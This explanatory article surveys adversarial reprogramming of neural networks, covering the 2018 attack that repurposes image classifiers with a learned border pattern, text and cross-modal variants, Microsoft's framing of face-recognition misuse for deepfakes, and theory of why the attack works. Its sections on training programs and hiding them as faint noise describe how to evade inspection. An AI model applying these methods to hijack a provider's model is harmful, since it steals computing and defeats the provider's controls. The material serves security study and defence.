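# Adversarial reprogramming: turning a deployed model to an attacker's task, and the misuse of face-recognition services for deepfakes

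## What is model reprogramming, and why is it linked to face recognition and deepfakes?

Adversarial reprogramming is a way of making a trained machine-learning model do a task its owner never intended. The attacker changes the model's inputs and how its outputs are interpreted, but leaves its weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Three researchers at Google Brain described the attack in 2018, working with models that recognise objects in photographs. A year later, Microsoft included it in a list of threats for its engineers to plan against. Microsoft's example was a poorly protected face-recognition service that outsiders could use to build a deepfake generator. Deepfakes are synthetic or altered images, videos or recordings that show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

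The illustration fits the definition poorly. Seeing why takes a little vocabulary.

### Classifiers, endpoints and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. The classifiers most relevant here were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and choose among 1,000 labels such as "ostrich" or "white shark". The model gives every label a score, which users often read as a probability, and outputs the highest-scoring label.

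Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers and offer an endpoint, or API, which is a network address that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Each input a customer sends is a query, and the provider normally bills and logs it. Some endpoints return only the highest-scoring label, while others also return the scores.

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can see. With white-box access, they can see the weights and calculate how slightly changing any pixel would affect the model's error. With black-box access, they see only outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box access more narrowly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces a provider already offers for normal use.

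The best-known attack on a working classifier is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. A sticker might make a self-driving car react to a stop sign that is not there, or subtly doctored photographs might lead an insurer's model to overestimate the damage to a car. The attacker may be satisfied with any mistake or may want a particular wrong answer. Attackers who want a particular answer must choose it in advance, so they learn nothing new from the model's output.

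### The 2018 definition

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, proposed a different goal: to get useful work out of the model. Suppose the model computes a function f, its original task. The attacker has inputs x of their own, possibly of quite another kind, and wants to know g(x), the answer to the attacker's task. They need two translations. One, h_f, turns the attacker's input into something the model will accept. The other, h_g, turns the model's output into an answer to the attacker's question. The attack works when

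h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x)

The formula describes three steps, from the inside out: disguising the input, running the model on it, and translating the result. In practice, the two sides agree for most inputs but not all, so researchers report accuracy, the share of inputs for which they agree.

Counting squares was the simplest case in the paper. The attacker has small pictures, 36 pixels wide, each containing one to ten white squares, and wants the classifier to count them. The translation h_f places a small picture in the middle of a 299-pixel image and fills the surrounding frame with a pattern of coloured pixels. The classifier processes this image as it would a photograph and returns an ImageNet label. The translation h_g assigns the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" means three squares and "ostrich" means ten. The attacker chooses these pairings arbitrarily,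 then searches for a frame that makes the classifier return the label assigned to the correct number.

That frame is the adversarial program, a single learned pattern that the attacker adds to every input. The list is the label mapping. The word "program" fits because the same pattern is used for every picture the attacker sends, whereas the usual adversarial perturbation is made for one image. The pattern can also be large and easy to see, because someone who sends their own pictures to a service often has no human viewer to deceive. Elsayed and colleagues put no limit on its size in their main experiments, although they showed that a nearly invisible pattern can work too.

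To build the program, the attacker needs labelled examples, in this case pictures whose number of squares they already know, because the search needs known answers to distinguish a good frame from a bad one. Once the program is built, they can paste in a picture whose count they do not know, and the victim's model works it out. This is what Elsayed and colleagues mean when they write that the attack works "without the attacker needing to compute the specific desired output". For each new picture, the attacker only adds a stored pattern and looks up a label, and the target network does nearly all the computing.

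Reprogramming resembles transfer learning, the common practice of adapting a model trained for one task to another. In transfer learning, the engineer can change the model's parameters or train a new final stage on top of it. An attacker who reaches the provider's copy through an endpoint can change only its inputs.

The definition also limits the use of reprogramming for deepfakes, because the attacker can only get results through the model's existing outputs. A classifier that returns one of 1,000 labels can distinguish at most 1,000 answers per query, which is plenty for counting squares but provides very little information for drawing a face. The formula allows h_g to be any consistent transformation, so it could in principle include elaborate processing of those outputs, but the attacker would have to build that processing.

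### Where the idea came from, and what its authors feared

Elsayed and colleagues name two forerunners from computer security. One is parasitic computing, in which one machine gets others to calculate for it through ordinary network traffic. A demonstration in 2001 relied on the checksum, a sum that every web server computes to check whether a message arrived intact. A desktop computer sent messages to servers in North America, Europe and Asia. Each message held one candidate answer to a logic puzzle, with the checksum set so that it came out right only if the answer was correct. The servers discarded messages with wrong answers as corrupt. They replied to messages with correct answers, if only with an error, so any reply told the sender that it had found a solution. The experimenters did not break into the servers, because they used only functions that were open to the whole internet.

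The other forerunner is the "weird machine". Bratus, Locasto and colleagues use this term in *Exploit Programming* for the unplanned computer that a hacker finds inside a piece of software and then programs. Carefully chosen inputs can let the attacker run whatever code they like. A reprogrammed network can look like a weird machine, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, but reprogramming is closer to parasitic computing because the attacker never gains control of the computer that runs the network.

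The most direct harm the researchers foresaw was theft of computing power. In their example, an attacker uses the image classifier of a cloud photo-storage service to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, and so opens spam accounts. They also imagined attackers turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots. Beyond theft, they saw a major danger that someone might use a provider's model for a task that the provider's code of ethics forbids. These were all predictions. The experiments used six ImageNet classifiers whose weights the researchers had, and nobody attacked a live service.

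The technique has since found legitimate uses. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, survey it as a way for engineers to adapt large models when they lack the resources to retrain them. The number of values to learn depends mostly on the size of the new task's inputs and outputs, and hardly at all on the size of the model. The survey groups reprogramming with prompt tuning, which adds learned values to a language model's input, and with giving a chatbot instructions and examples. It also criticizes researchers for using these terms interchangeably or with conflicting meanings. Model owners can reprogram their own models to protect them. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) aims to keep a model working well for honest users while making copies trained on its answers useless.

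"Model reprogramming" is a neutral term, and "adversarial" adds that the model's owner has not agreed to it. The basic technique has changed very little. Recent security work such as *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) still relies on the 2018 paper's description of the attack, in which a single learned pattern, added to every input, makes a classifier perform an entirely different task.

### How faces came into it

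*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, November 2019) lists eleven threats for Microsoft's engineers to consider when they review a product's design. The sixth is "Neural Net Reprogramming", which it describes in the usual way, as an adversary using a specially crafted query to make a system perform a task its creator did not intend.

The example, however, describes weak access controls on a facial recognition API, which let third parties build the service into apps meant to harm Microsoft customers, "such as a deep fakes generator". A facial recognition API takes pictures of faces and typically returns a score for how likely two of them are to show the same person. The example mentions no crafted query, and Marshall and colleagues do not explain how a deepfake generator would use such a service.

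They rate the threat "Important to Critical", the upper end of their scale. Each entry also names a parallel from conventional security, such as denial of service, and they describe this one as an abuse scenario. They add that staff are more likely to disable the offender's account than to open a security incident. That response is compatible with the high rating, because severity measures how much harm the misuse could do, while the response depends on where the fault lies. If the problem is one bad customer, removing that customer is a reasonable fix. The mitigations they list likewise restrict who may call the service and do not include filtering strange inputs.

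The companion document is a "bug bar", a table that helps security staff sort incoming reports. In it, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) repeat the face-recognition example and classify it as an "abuse/account takedown scenario".

Earlier in the threat-modelling guide, Marshall and colleagues warn about outsiders who use valid credentials in ways that are "inappropriate", though they note that there is a grey area here. They tell reviewers to ask whether a third party could build a façade around the model to repurpose it and harm Microsoft or its customers. One of their example attacks is an unscrupulous partner who puts a presentation layer over facial recognition APIs to produce deepfakes. They list Neural Net Reprogramming among the related threats. The partner in this scenario may have passed every login check, but the controls are weak because nobody checks what the partner does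 with the service's output.

### One label, two kinds of misuse

The guide's description of reprogramming comes almost word for word from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), the taxonomy that Marshall and colleagues used to organise their list. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, then at Microsoft, worked on both. The guide's example is not from the taxonomy, which illustrates reprogramming with the square-counting experiment and the CAPTCHA scenario. The taxonomy also records whether each deliberate attack violates access or authorisation in the traditional technological sense. Reprogramming does not, because the attacker needs no special privileges and submits crafted queries the same way a legitimate user submits an image.

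The two documents therefore describe different failures. In the taxonomy, access control works as designed, but the attack succeeds because of how the model responds to unusual inputs. In the guide's example, the model responds as it should, but the wrong people can use it, or the right people can use it for the wrong purpose. The phrase "a task that deviates from the creator's original intent" could describe both cases, but only the taxonomy's attack involves a specially crafted query.

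This leaves two readings of the face-recognition example. In the first, strict reprogramming, someone learns an adversarial program that makes a face recogniser perform a different task, and that task helps to make deepfakes. In the second, plain misuse of an endpoint, the recogniser still compares faces, and a deepfake maker exploits the comparisons because the provider has not prevented it. Marshall and colleagues' wording, which mentions partners, façades and account takedowns, favours plain misuse. Assessing the strict reading requires evidence on whether reprogramming works through commercial endpoints at all, and whether a recogniser's outputs could carry anything a deepfake maker needs. Assessing plain misuse requires evidence on how useful ordinary match scores are to a deepfake maker, and how well providers control access to them.

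Both readings can describe a vulnerability if the provider's policy forbids the use in question. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses a broad definition from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws. It defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. If an endpoint admits the wrong callers, an administrator can fix its configuration without touching the model. A network that someone can reprogram has a weakness in the algorithm itself, which other models built the same way are likely to share.

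American hacking law is similarly divided on reprogramming. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to a paying user who reprograms an image-recognition service. The Act forbids a user to "exceed authorized access", and courts then disagreed about what that meant. On the narrow reading, a user breaks the Act only by getting past a technical barrier, which a reprogrammer does not do. On the broad reading, breaching the terms of service could be enough, and terms that forbid interference with the service would probably cover the attack. In 2021 the Supreme Court took a narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States*, as Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues had expected.

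They also thought that reprogramming would violate a separate clause on intentional damage to a computer, since it impairs the "integrity" or "availability" of the system. This part of the argument is weaker. They say ordinary adversarial examples do not violate the clause, because such queries destroy and corrupt nothing and leave the system as usable as before. The same is true of reprogramming, which changes neither the model's weights nor the answers other customers get.

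### What became of the category

Microsoft's bug bar now refers readers to a newer scheme for rating AI flaws, which has no separate entry for reprogramming. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced three categories: manipulating a model's responses, tampering with its training, and inferring secrets from its outputs. The first category included the closest match to reprogramming, "command injection", which covered instructions that make a model "perform a completely different task". These instructions could be specially crafted images as well as text. But Microsoft excluded cases that affect only the attacker, such as when nobody else sees the manipulated response. The square-counter and the CAPTCHA-solver fit this exclusion fairly closely, because they send their own pictures and read their own answers, though the provider loses some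 computing time.

Microsoft has since changed the table again. It now lists "prompt injection" in place of command injection, and rates a prompt injection Important or Critical only if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf. If the attacker only influences the output, Microsoft calls this a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI. The current table does not mention face recognition or deepfakes.

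Concern about ordinary misuse of AI systems has lasted better than the term "reprogramming", which was once applied to it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a more recent guide to threat modelling, deals mainly with prompt injection and agents that misuse their tools, and does not cover reprogramming. It tells design teams to ask who the adversary is, what they want, and how the system could help them, intentionally or not. An engineer who asked those questions about a face-recognition API could still arrive at the 2019 deepfake example.

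## How is an adversarial program made, and how well does it work?

An attacker makes an adversarial program much as an engineer trains a neural network, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the attacker trains part of the input image instead. The 2018 method needs white-box access because every training step uses the input gradient, which describes how the model's error changes as each pixel changes. It also needs enough computing power to run the model many thousands of times.

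### The 2018 method, step by step

Suppose the target classifier accepts colour images of n × n pixels, and the attacker's pictures are smaller, at k × k pixels. The attacker makes an n × n image, X, by placing a small picture in the centre and setting all the surrounding colour values to 0, on the scale from −1 to 1 that the classifiers in the experiment used.

Next comes the adversarial program P, which fills the border:

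P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is a grid of n × n × 3 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Training changes only these numbers. M is a mask of the same size, with 0 where the attacker's picture sits and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of W by the matching entry of M, which blanks out the centre. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the border's colours are always valid, however large the entries of W become. The mask is optional. Elsayed and colleagues used it only to make the images easier to look at, and without it the pattern would also lie on top of the attacker's picture.

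The image that the attacker sends is the sum of the two:

X_adv = X + P

The attacker must also fix the label mapping before training starts, with either one ImageNet label or several for each answer.

What remains is to find a good W. For each training picture the attacker knows the right answer, y, and wants the classifier to give a high probability to the label that stands for y. Training therefore looks for the W that makes this quantity as small as possible across the training pictures:

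−log Pr(label for y | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the log loss, which is close to zero when the classifier gives the right label a high probability and rises steeply as that probability approaches zero. The loss is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and about 3.9 at 0.02. The second term is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W, multiplied by a small constant, λ, which was 0.01 or 0.05 in the experiments. This penalty discourages extreme values in W, which helps to stop the program from fitting accidental details of the training pictures.

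Ordinary training works backwards through the network to calculate how the loss depends on each weight. To train an adversarial program, the attacker continues this calculation back to the pixels of the border, and from there to W. At each step, the attacker shifts every entry of W slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Elsayed and colleagues used Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each value, and shrank the steps as training went on.

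### Counting squares, from picture to answer

The small pictures in the square-counting task have room for 16 squares, each 9 pixels wide, and the researchers filled between one and ten of the places at random. Each picture is 36 pixels wide and sits inside a 299-pixel-wide image, so the border contains (299² − 36²) × 3 = 264,315 adjustable values. That is about 1% of the nearly 24 million weights in Inception V3, one of the networks under attack.

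The label mapping assigns "tiger shark" to a training picture with four squares. With an untrained border, the classifier might give that label a probability close to zero, so the loss is high. The input gradient indicates which border pixels to brighten or darken to raise the probability. Training on a picture with seven squares adjusts the same border to make "stingray", the label for seven, more likely. Because every picture uses the same border, training produces a pattern that makes the classifier's answer depend on the number of squares in the middle. For Inception V3, training ran for 100,000 steps, each using 200 pictures spread over four graphics processors.

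After training, the attacker submits a new picture inside the finished border. The classifier calculates a probability for each of its 1,000 labels and returns the most likely one, "tiger shark", which the attacker reads as "four".

The network could also return one of the 990 labels that have no meaning in the attacker's task. Attackers who can see all the scores can avoid this by ignoring the scores for those labels. For handwritten digits, *ReproMIA* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes keeping only the first ten of the 1,000 scores.

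### Results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues trained programs for six ImageNet classifiers and several tasks, including classifying images from MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on either. The table shows the percentage of test images for which the decoded answer was right.

| Network | Counting squares | MNIST | MNIST, pixels shuffled | CIFAR-10 |
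|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 |

The counting results show that a program can work with an arbitrary label mapping, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle pictures it wasn't trained on. Placing one to ten squares in 16 positions gives only 58,650 different pictures, so the 100,000 test pictures must include repeats, and many of them probably appeared in training too.

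The MNIST results show that the program did not merely memorise its training digits. Inception V3 scored 97.8% on those digits and 97.5% on separate test digits. If the program had only memorised the training digits, the second score would have been far lower.

CIFAR-10 was harder. The best accuracy was 69%, and training took 300,000 steps. Elsayed and colleagues compare this to the accuracy of a typical fully connected network, a simple design with no built-in information about how images are laid out. The attacker gets a mediocre photograph classifier, but it costs almost nothing to run once the program exists.

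The method works on digits even without the lines and curves that they share with photographs and that an ImageNet classifier already detects. When the researchers shuffled the pixels of the MNIST digits, destroying any visible shape, accuracy stayed at around 97%, and four of the six networks did slightly better than on the intact digits. Resemblance to photographs matters more for harder images. When Elsayed and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled CIFAR-10 images for the published version of the paper, accuracy fell, though it remained comparable to that of fully connected networks.

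Another experiment used a copy of Inception V3 that had gone through adversarial training, a standard defence in which engineers add adversarial examples to the training data. The defence made almost no difference. The reprogrammed network scored 97.52% on MNIST, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version when reprogrammed. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to familiar kinds of picture, but an adversarial program can make large changes and is combined with pictures of a different kind. The result covers only one network and one easy task, but it shows that a model hardened against adversarial examples is not necessarily safe from reprogramming.

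### Hiding the program

A bright patterned frame around a tiny digit would look odd to anyone who checked the queries. Elsayed and colleagues used MNIST digits to test three ways of making a program for Inception V3 less conspicuous.

The researchers first made the program smaller. A program covering 55% of the image's pixels reached 96% accuracy, one covering 24% reached 95%, and one covering 5% reached 83%. They then made it fainter by limiting how far it could change any pixel.

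In the most elaborate version, the researchers also hid the digit. They shuffled its pixels in a fixed order, reduced both the digit and the program to a small fraction of the normal brightness range, and added the result to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. To a person, the image looked like the original photograph with slight noise, but the classifier's answer still depended on the hidden digit. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 96% across the faint and hidden versions.

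These results show that a person inspecting single images cannot reliably detect the attack. Comparing many queries could still reveal it, because the attack hid every digit in the same photograph. A provider that kept records would see one customer submitting nearly identical pictures thousands of times. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that more complex hiding schemes could make detection harder, but they did not build any.

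### Text classifiers

The 2018 method relies on changing pixels by tiny amounts, which can't be done with words. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) replaced the added pattern with a learned substitution table, which maps each letter or word in the attacker's text to an item in the target model's vocabulary.

The choice depends on the item and its neighbours, in a window of five. Each item in the window contributes a score for every entry in the target model's vocabulary. The program adds up the scores for each entry, converts the totals into probabilities and draws one entry. The surnames contain 66 different characters and the classifier of English questions has a vocabulary of 1,205 words, so the table for turning surnames into input for that classifier needs 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 values.

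Picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so the gradient cannot pass through it. In white-box training, where the researchers had access to the model's weights, they fed the model a weighted blend of words and gradually sharpened the blend until one word dominated. They also trained programs without access to the weights, but these were less accurate.

One target model sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. An adversarial program repurposed it to classify surnames as Dutch, Scottish, Polish, Korean or Portuguese. The program turned "Murphy" into a string that included "world", "live" and "city". The model classified this as a question about a location, which the label mapping translated as "Scottish". "Henriques" became a string that contained "Who" twice, which the model classified as a question about a person, and the mapping translated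 this as "Portuguese". The program used words that the model already associated with each category. The reprogrammed model also made mistakes, such as classifying "Maly", a Polish name in the data, as Scottish.

With white-box access, three types of reprogrammed network reached 97.0% to 99.7% accuracy on the surname task, compared with 99.8% or 99.9% for networks trained directly on surnames. Film-review classifiers reprogrammed to judge whether Arabic tweets were positive or negative scored 87% to 88%, about the same as networks trained on the tweets.

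The substitution table has so many adjustable values that it might be solving the task by itself. To check this, Neekhara and colleagues trained a small one-layer network from scratch with the same five-item window. Its accuracy was 72% on surnames, 84% on questions and 75% on the tweets, lower than white-box reprogramming in every case. Most reprogrammed networks with random weights also did much worse than trained ones. Both comparisons suggest that much of the ability comes from the target model's training. Accuracy also dropped markedly when the program substituted each item without using its neighbours, which shows that the window matters too.

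### Image classifiers that read text and DNA

Three years later, in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, the same group (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) made image classifiers trained on ImageNet sort reviews, news articles and DNA sequences. Their program is a dictionary of small coloured squares, one for each word or DNA base. To submit a sentence, the attacker looks up the square for each word and lays the squares out in order on an image 384 pixels wide. With squares of 16 × 16 pixels, one image holds up to 576 words. Training adjusts the colours of the squares in the same way as the 2018 method adjusts the border.

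They also improved the label mapping by giving each answer ten ImageNet labels instead of one. An answer's score is the highest score among its ten labels, so the attacker still needs only the top label after training.

The table gives their results for EfficientNet, one of the four networks they attacked, as percentages of test items. The first two columns of figures show the best classifiers they trained from scratch for each task, with one column for neural networks and the other for simple programs that count words or short sequences. The last column shows the results when the tiles are hidden as faint noise in a photograph.

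| Task | Neural network from scratch | Counting from scratch | Reprogrammed EfficientNet | Reprogrammed and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 95.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 81.2 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 90.0 | 88.5 | 87.3 | 81.4 |
| News articles, 4 topics | 92.1 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| Wikipedia abstracts, 14 topics | 98.1 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 79.5 |
| DNA, type of splice junction | 93.3 | 72.2 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
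| DNA, bound to a histone protein or not | 86.8 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 75.4 |

The text results are poor evidence that a network trained on photographs analyses sentences, because counting words does about as well. The splice-junction task is better evidence, because the reprogrammed networks succeed where counting fails. A splice junction is a boundary between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, and recognising one requires attention to the order of the bases. The best reprogrammed network, a Vision Transformer, reached 95.3% and beat the networks trained from scratch, but only by ten correct answers on 490 test sequences.

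Neekhara and colleagues also measured how much computing the attacker saves. The attacker prepares the input, and the image classifier's owner supplies the rest of the computing. Preparing a 500-word input took 7.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about a twentieth of the time that the faster of two purpose-built text classifiers needed for the whole classification.

In another experiment, they let the attacker see the scores for only three ImageNet labels and asked for Wikipedia abstracts to be sorted into 14 topics. Three labels alone could separate only three topics, but scores vary continuously, and a learned formula that combined the three scores let the Vision Transformer place 96.3% of the abstracts in the right topic. An endpoint that returns scores therefore gives an attacker far more usable information than one that returns only a label.

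### From attack to engineering tool

Most research on the technique now concerns its legitimate uses. Ye and colleagues describe this change as a new view of an old weakness, because the sensitivity that lets a small pattern make a classifier fail also lets a well-chosen pattern make it useful. When the inputs are images, engineers call the method visual reprogramming and the learned pattern a visual prompt. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a visual prompt as a trainable noise pattern added to input images, a definition that could also describe the 2018 attack. Engineers either place the pattern around the picture, as Elsayed and colleagues did, or lay it over the whole picture like a watermark.

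Some of the new uses are in security. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses reprogramming to disable backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model during training and can trigger with a secret pattern. The model's user trains a transformation that alters every input enough to disrupt the pattern, and reassigns the output labels so that ordinary inputs still get the right answers. Huang and colleagues use learned patterns to improve tests of whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

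Accuracy has improved a great deal since 2018, partly because the models are better. Many recent experiments use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with written descriptions. In *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP to 11 image collections, including aircraft, cars, flowers and satellite photographs, with only 16 training examples per category. Their best version averaged 82.7% accuracy, three percentage points above the previous method. Most of their changes are on the output side, where they learn how to weigh several written descriptions of each category and how to correct for categories that CLIP tends to confuse.

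The way the classifier's answers are read matters more than the 2018 design implied. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reading them on 12 image collections, using ResNet-18, a fairly small ImageNet network. Assigning one arbitrary label to each answer, as in 2018, gave an average accuracy of 27.2%, and 63.0% on CIFAR-10, which is within the range that Elsayed and colleagues found. The new method averaged 68.6%, and reached 86.2% on CIFAR-10, without training the border.

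It uses all 1,000 scores. The engineer runs the training pictures through the network once and records the average set of scores for each category and how the scores usually vary within a category. The engineer then assigns each new picture to the category whose average its scores match best, giving less weight to scores that vary a lot. A picture of a cat might produce a characteristic mixture of low scores for dozens of unrelated labels, and a one-to-one label mapping discards this information.

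Part of the gain in that comparison came from the new method also enlarging the pictures inside the border. A fairer test used the watermark form, in which every method enlarged the pictures equally. The new way of reading the scores averaged 69.1% in that test, compared with 50.7% for the best earlier method that worked out its label mapping without gradient descent and 60.8% for one that learned a mapping together with the pattern.

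Training the pattern still helps when the new pictures are very different from the photographs the network was trained on. In the watermark test, the new method's accuracy on a collection of house numbers rose from 60.6% with an untrained pattern to 84.7% after 20 rounds of training. Its accuracy on traffic signs rose from 75.9% to 84.5%. Training the pattern did not improve accuracy on most of the other collections, which consist largely of ordinary photographs.

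## Why does reprogramming work, and when does it fail?

An adversarial program is the same for every input, but it has to make the network give different answers to different inputs. This is possible only if the network is nonlinear, meaning that its response to one part of an image depends on the rest of the image. Nonlinearity is not enough, because on some networks every program that researchers tried has failed. Training seems to matter a great deal, but the evidence on how it matters is mixed.

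### Why the model must be nonlinear

Elsayed and colleagues made the case against linear models with one line of algebra. A linear model computes the score for a label by multiplying each input value by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Here the input has two parts, the attacker's picture x and the program p, with weights v_x and v_p:

score = v_x · x + v_p · p

The second term is the same for every picture, because p is. The program can therefore raise or lower a label's score by a fixed amount, which makes the model more or less likely to choose that label whatever the picture. It cannot change how the model processes the picture. If brightening a certain pixel normally adds 2 to the score for "ostrich", it still adds 2 when the program is present.

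Most image classifiers contain ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Consider a tiny network with two such neurons and one input, x, which is either 1 or −1:

output = max(0, x + b₁) + max(0, −x + b₂)

If the program sets b₁ = 0 and b₂ = −1, the second neuron always outputs zero, and the network returns 1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. If the program sets b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 0, the first neuron always outputs zero instead, and the answers swap. The program changes which neuron affects the output without changing the weights on x.

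The constants b₁ and b₂ are biases, and Elsayed and colleagues describe their program as equivalent to a change in the biases of the network's first layer. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that choosing the biases alone can almost certainly make a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and fixed random weights approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, if the layer is wide enough. The proof gives most neurons such low biases that they never fire, which leaves a smaller network whose weights happen to be right. This requires an extremely wide layer, but much narrower layers worked in experiments. A network with 32,000 neurons and a single set of random weights handled seven image-classification tasks, with different biases for each, and on most of them it performed nearly as well as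 a fully trained network of the same size.

An attacker has less freedom than this, because they choose pixels, and each pixel affects many neurons at once.

A similar question has come up with prefix-tuning, which adapts a language model by putting learned vectors ahead of the text it processes. Work from 2023 concluded that a prefix can only add a bias to the output of the attention layers, which set how strongly each word influences the others. The experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) contradict this, because prefixes significantly changed the pattern of attention. The prefixes still performed badly, so being able to change how a model processes its data does not guarantee a good result on the new task.

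### The first-order account

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tried to explain success and failure by approximating the loss with a straight line. For each of the attacker's training pictures, they take the input gradient over the pixels that the program may change. They then average these gradients over all the pictures to get g. For a small program δ, the average loss is approximately

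L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ · g

where L(0) is the loss with a blank border. Every entry of δ must lie between −1 and 1. Where an entry of g is positive, raising that pixel value raises the loss, so the best choice is −1, and where it is negative the best choice is +1. The best program is therefore δ* = −sign(g), and substituting it gives

L(δ*) ≈ L(0) − ‖g‖₁

The L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. It grows with the number of pixels the program may change, because the sum has more terms. It also depends on whether the gradients for different pictures agree, because gradients that disagree cancel out when averaged. Zheng and colleagues measure this agreement with the gradient alignment r, which lies between 0 and 1:

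r = ‖g‖₁ / (average L1 norm of the gradients for single pictures)

Suppose there are two pictures and two adjustable pixels. If both pictures have the gradient (1, 2), the average is also (1, 2). All three gradients have a norm of 3, so r = 1, and the program (−1, −1) lowers the loss by 3 on both pictures. If the gradients are instead (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), with a norm of 1, so r = 1/3. Any change to the second pixel that lowers the loss on one picture now raises it on the other.

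Alignment can be perfect even when the gradients point in different directions. For the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), r is again 1, because each picture depends on a different pixel and one program can suit both.

### Fourteen tasks and a surprising failure

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on fourteen combinations of network, original task and attacker's task. They used two well-known designs, AlexNet and EfficientNet, and a small convolutional network called CWNet. The table shows nine of these combinations, with figures in percent. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%.

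| Trained on | Attacker's task | Network | Accuracy | r before training the program | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 90.1 | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 49.1 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | CWNet | 45.3 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
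| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8 | 92.1 | 5.3 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | CWNet | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
| Nothing | MNIST | AlexNet | 20.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Nothing | MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Reprogramming networks trained on handwritten Chinese digits to classify the Arabic digits of MNIST failed, although Zheng and colleagues had expected it to be easy because both tasks involve reading digits. Networks trained on photographs of animals and objects could be reprogrammed to classify both kinds of digit. CWNet's small size cannot be the whole explanation, because AlexNet also failed after training on Chinese digits but succeeded after training on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks did not benefit from a wider choice of labels either, since the researchers used only ten of their 1,000 outputs. The researchers suggest that a network of any size learns a simple function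 when trained on a small, simple dataset, which leaves little for an adversarial program to exploit.

Across the fourteen tasks, alignment after training the program had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Alignment before training had no significant correlation with accuracy, mainly because the two networks trained on Chinese digits started with alignment above 92%, yet reprogramming them failed. It also made no difference whether a network's answers already fitted the label mapping. With a blank border, accuracy was around 10% in nearly every task, including those where reprogramming later succeeded.

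### Can a straight line explain a nonlinear effect?

The first-order account is compatible with the argument that reprogramming needs a nonlinear model, because it treats the loss as linear only in the program. In a nonlinear network, the slope can still depend on the picture in complicated ways, which is how one change to the border can lower the loss on a three and a seven at the same time.

Applying the formula to a linear model shows the difference. With the log loss, the average gradient for such a model is

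g = Σ (p_k − q_k) v_k

where the sum runs over the labels, p_k is the average probability the model gives to label k, q_k is the share of pictures that should get that label, and v_k holds the label's weights on the border. If the model calls every digit a "tench", g can be large, and a program can cut the loss a good deal by spreading the probability evenly over all ten labels. Once the averages match, g is zero and training stops, even if the model is still guessing. A large first-order gain therefore does not have to mean any gain in accuracy.

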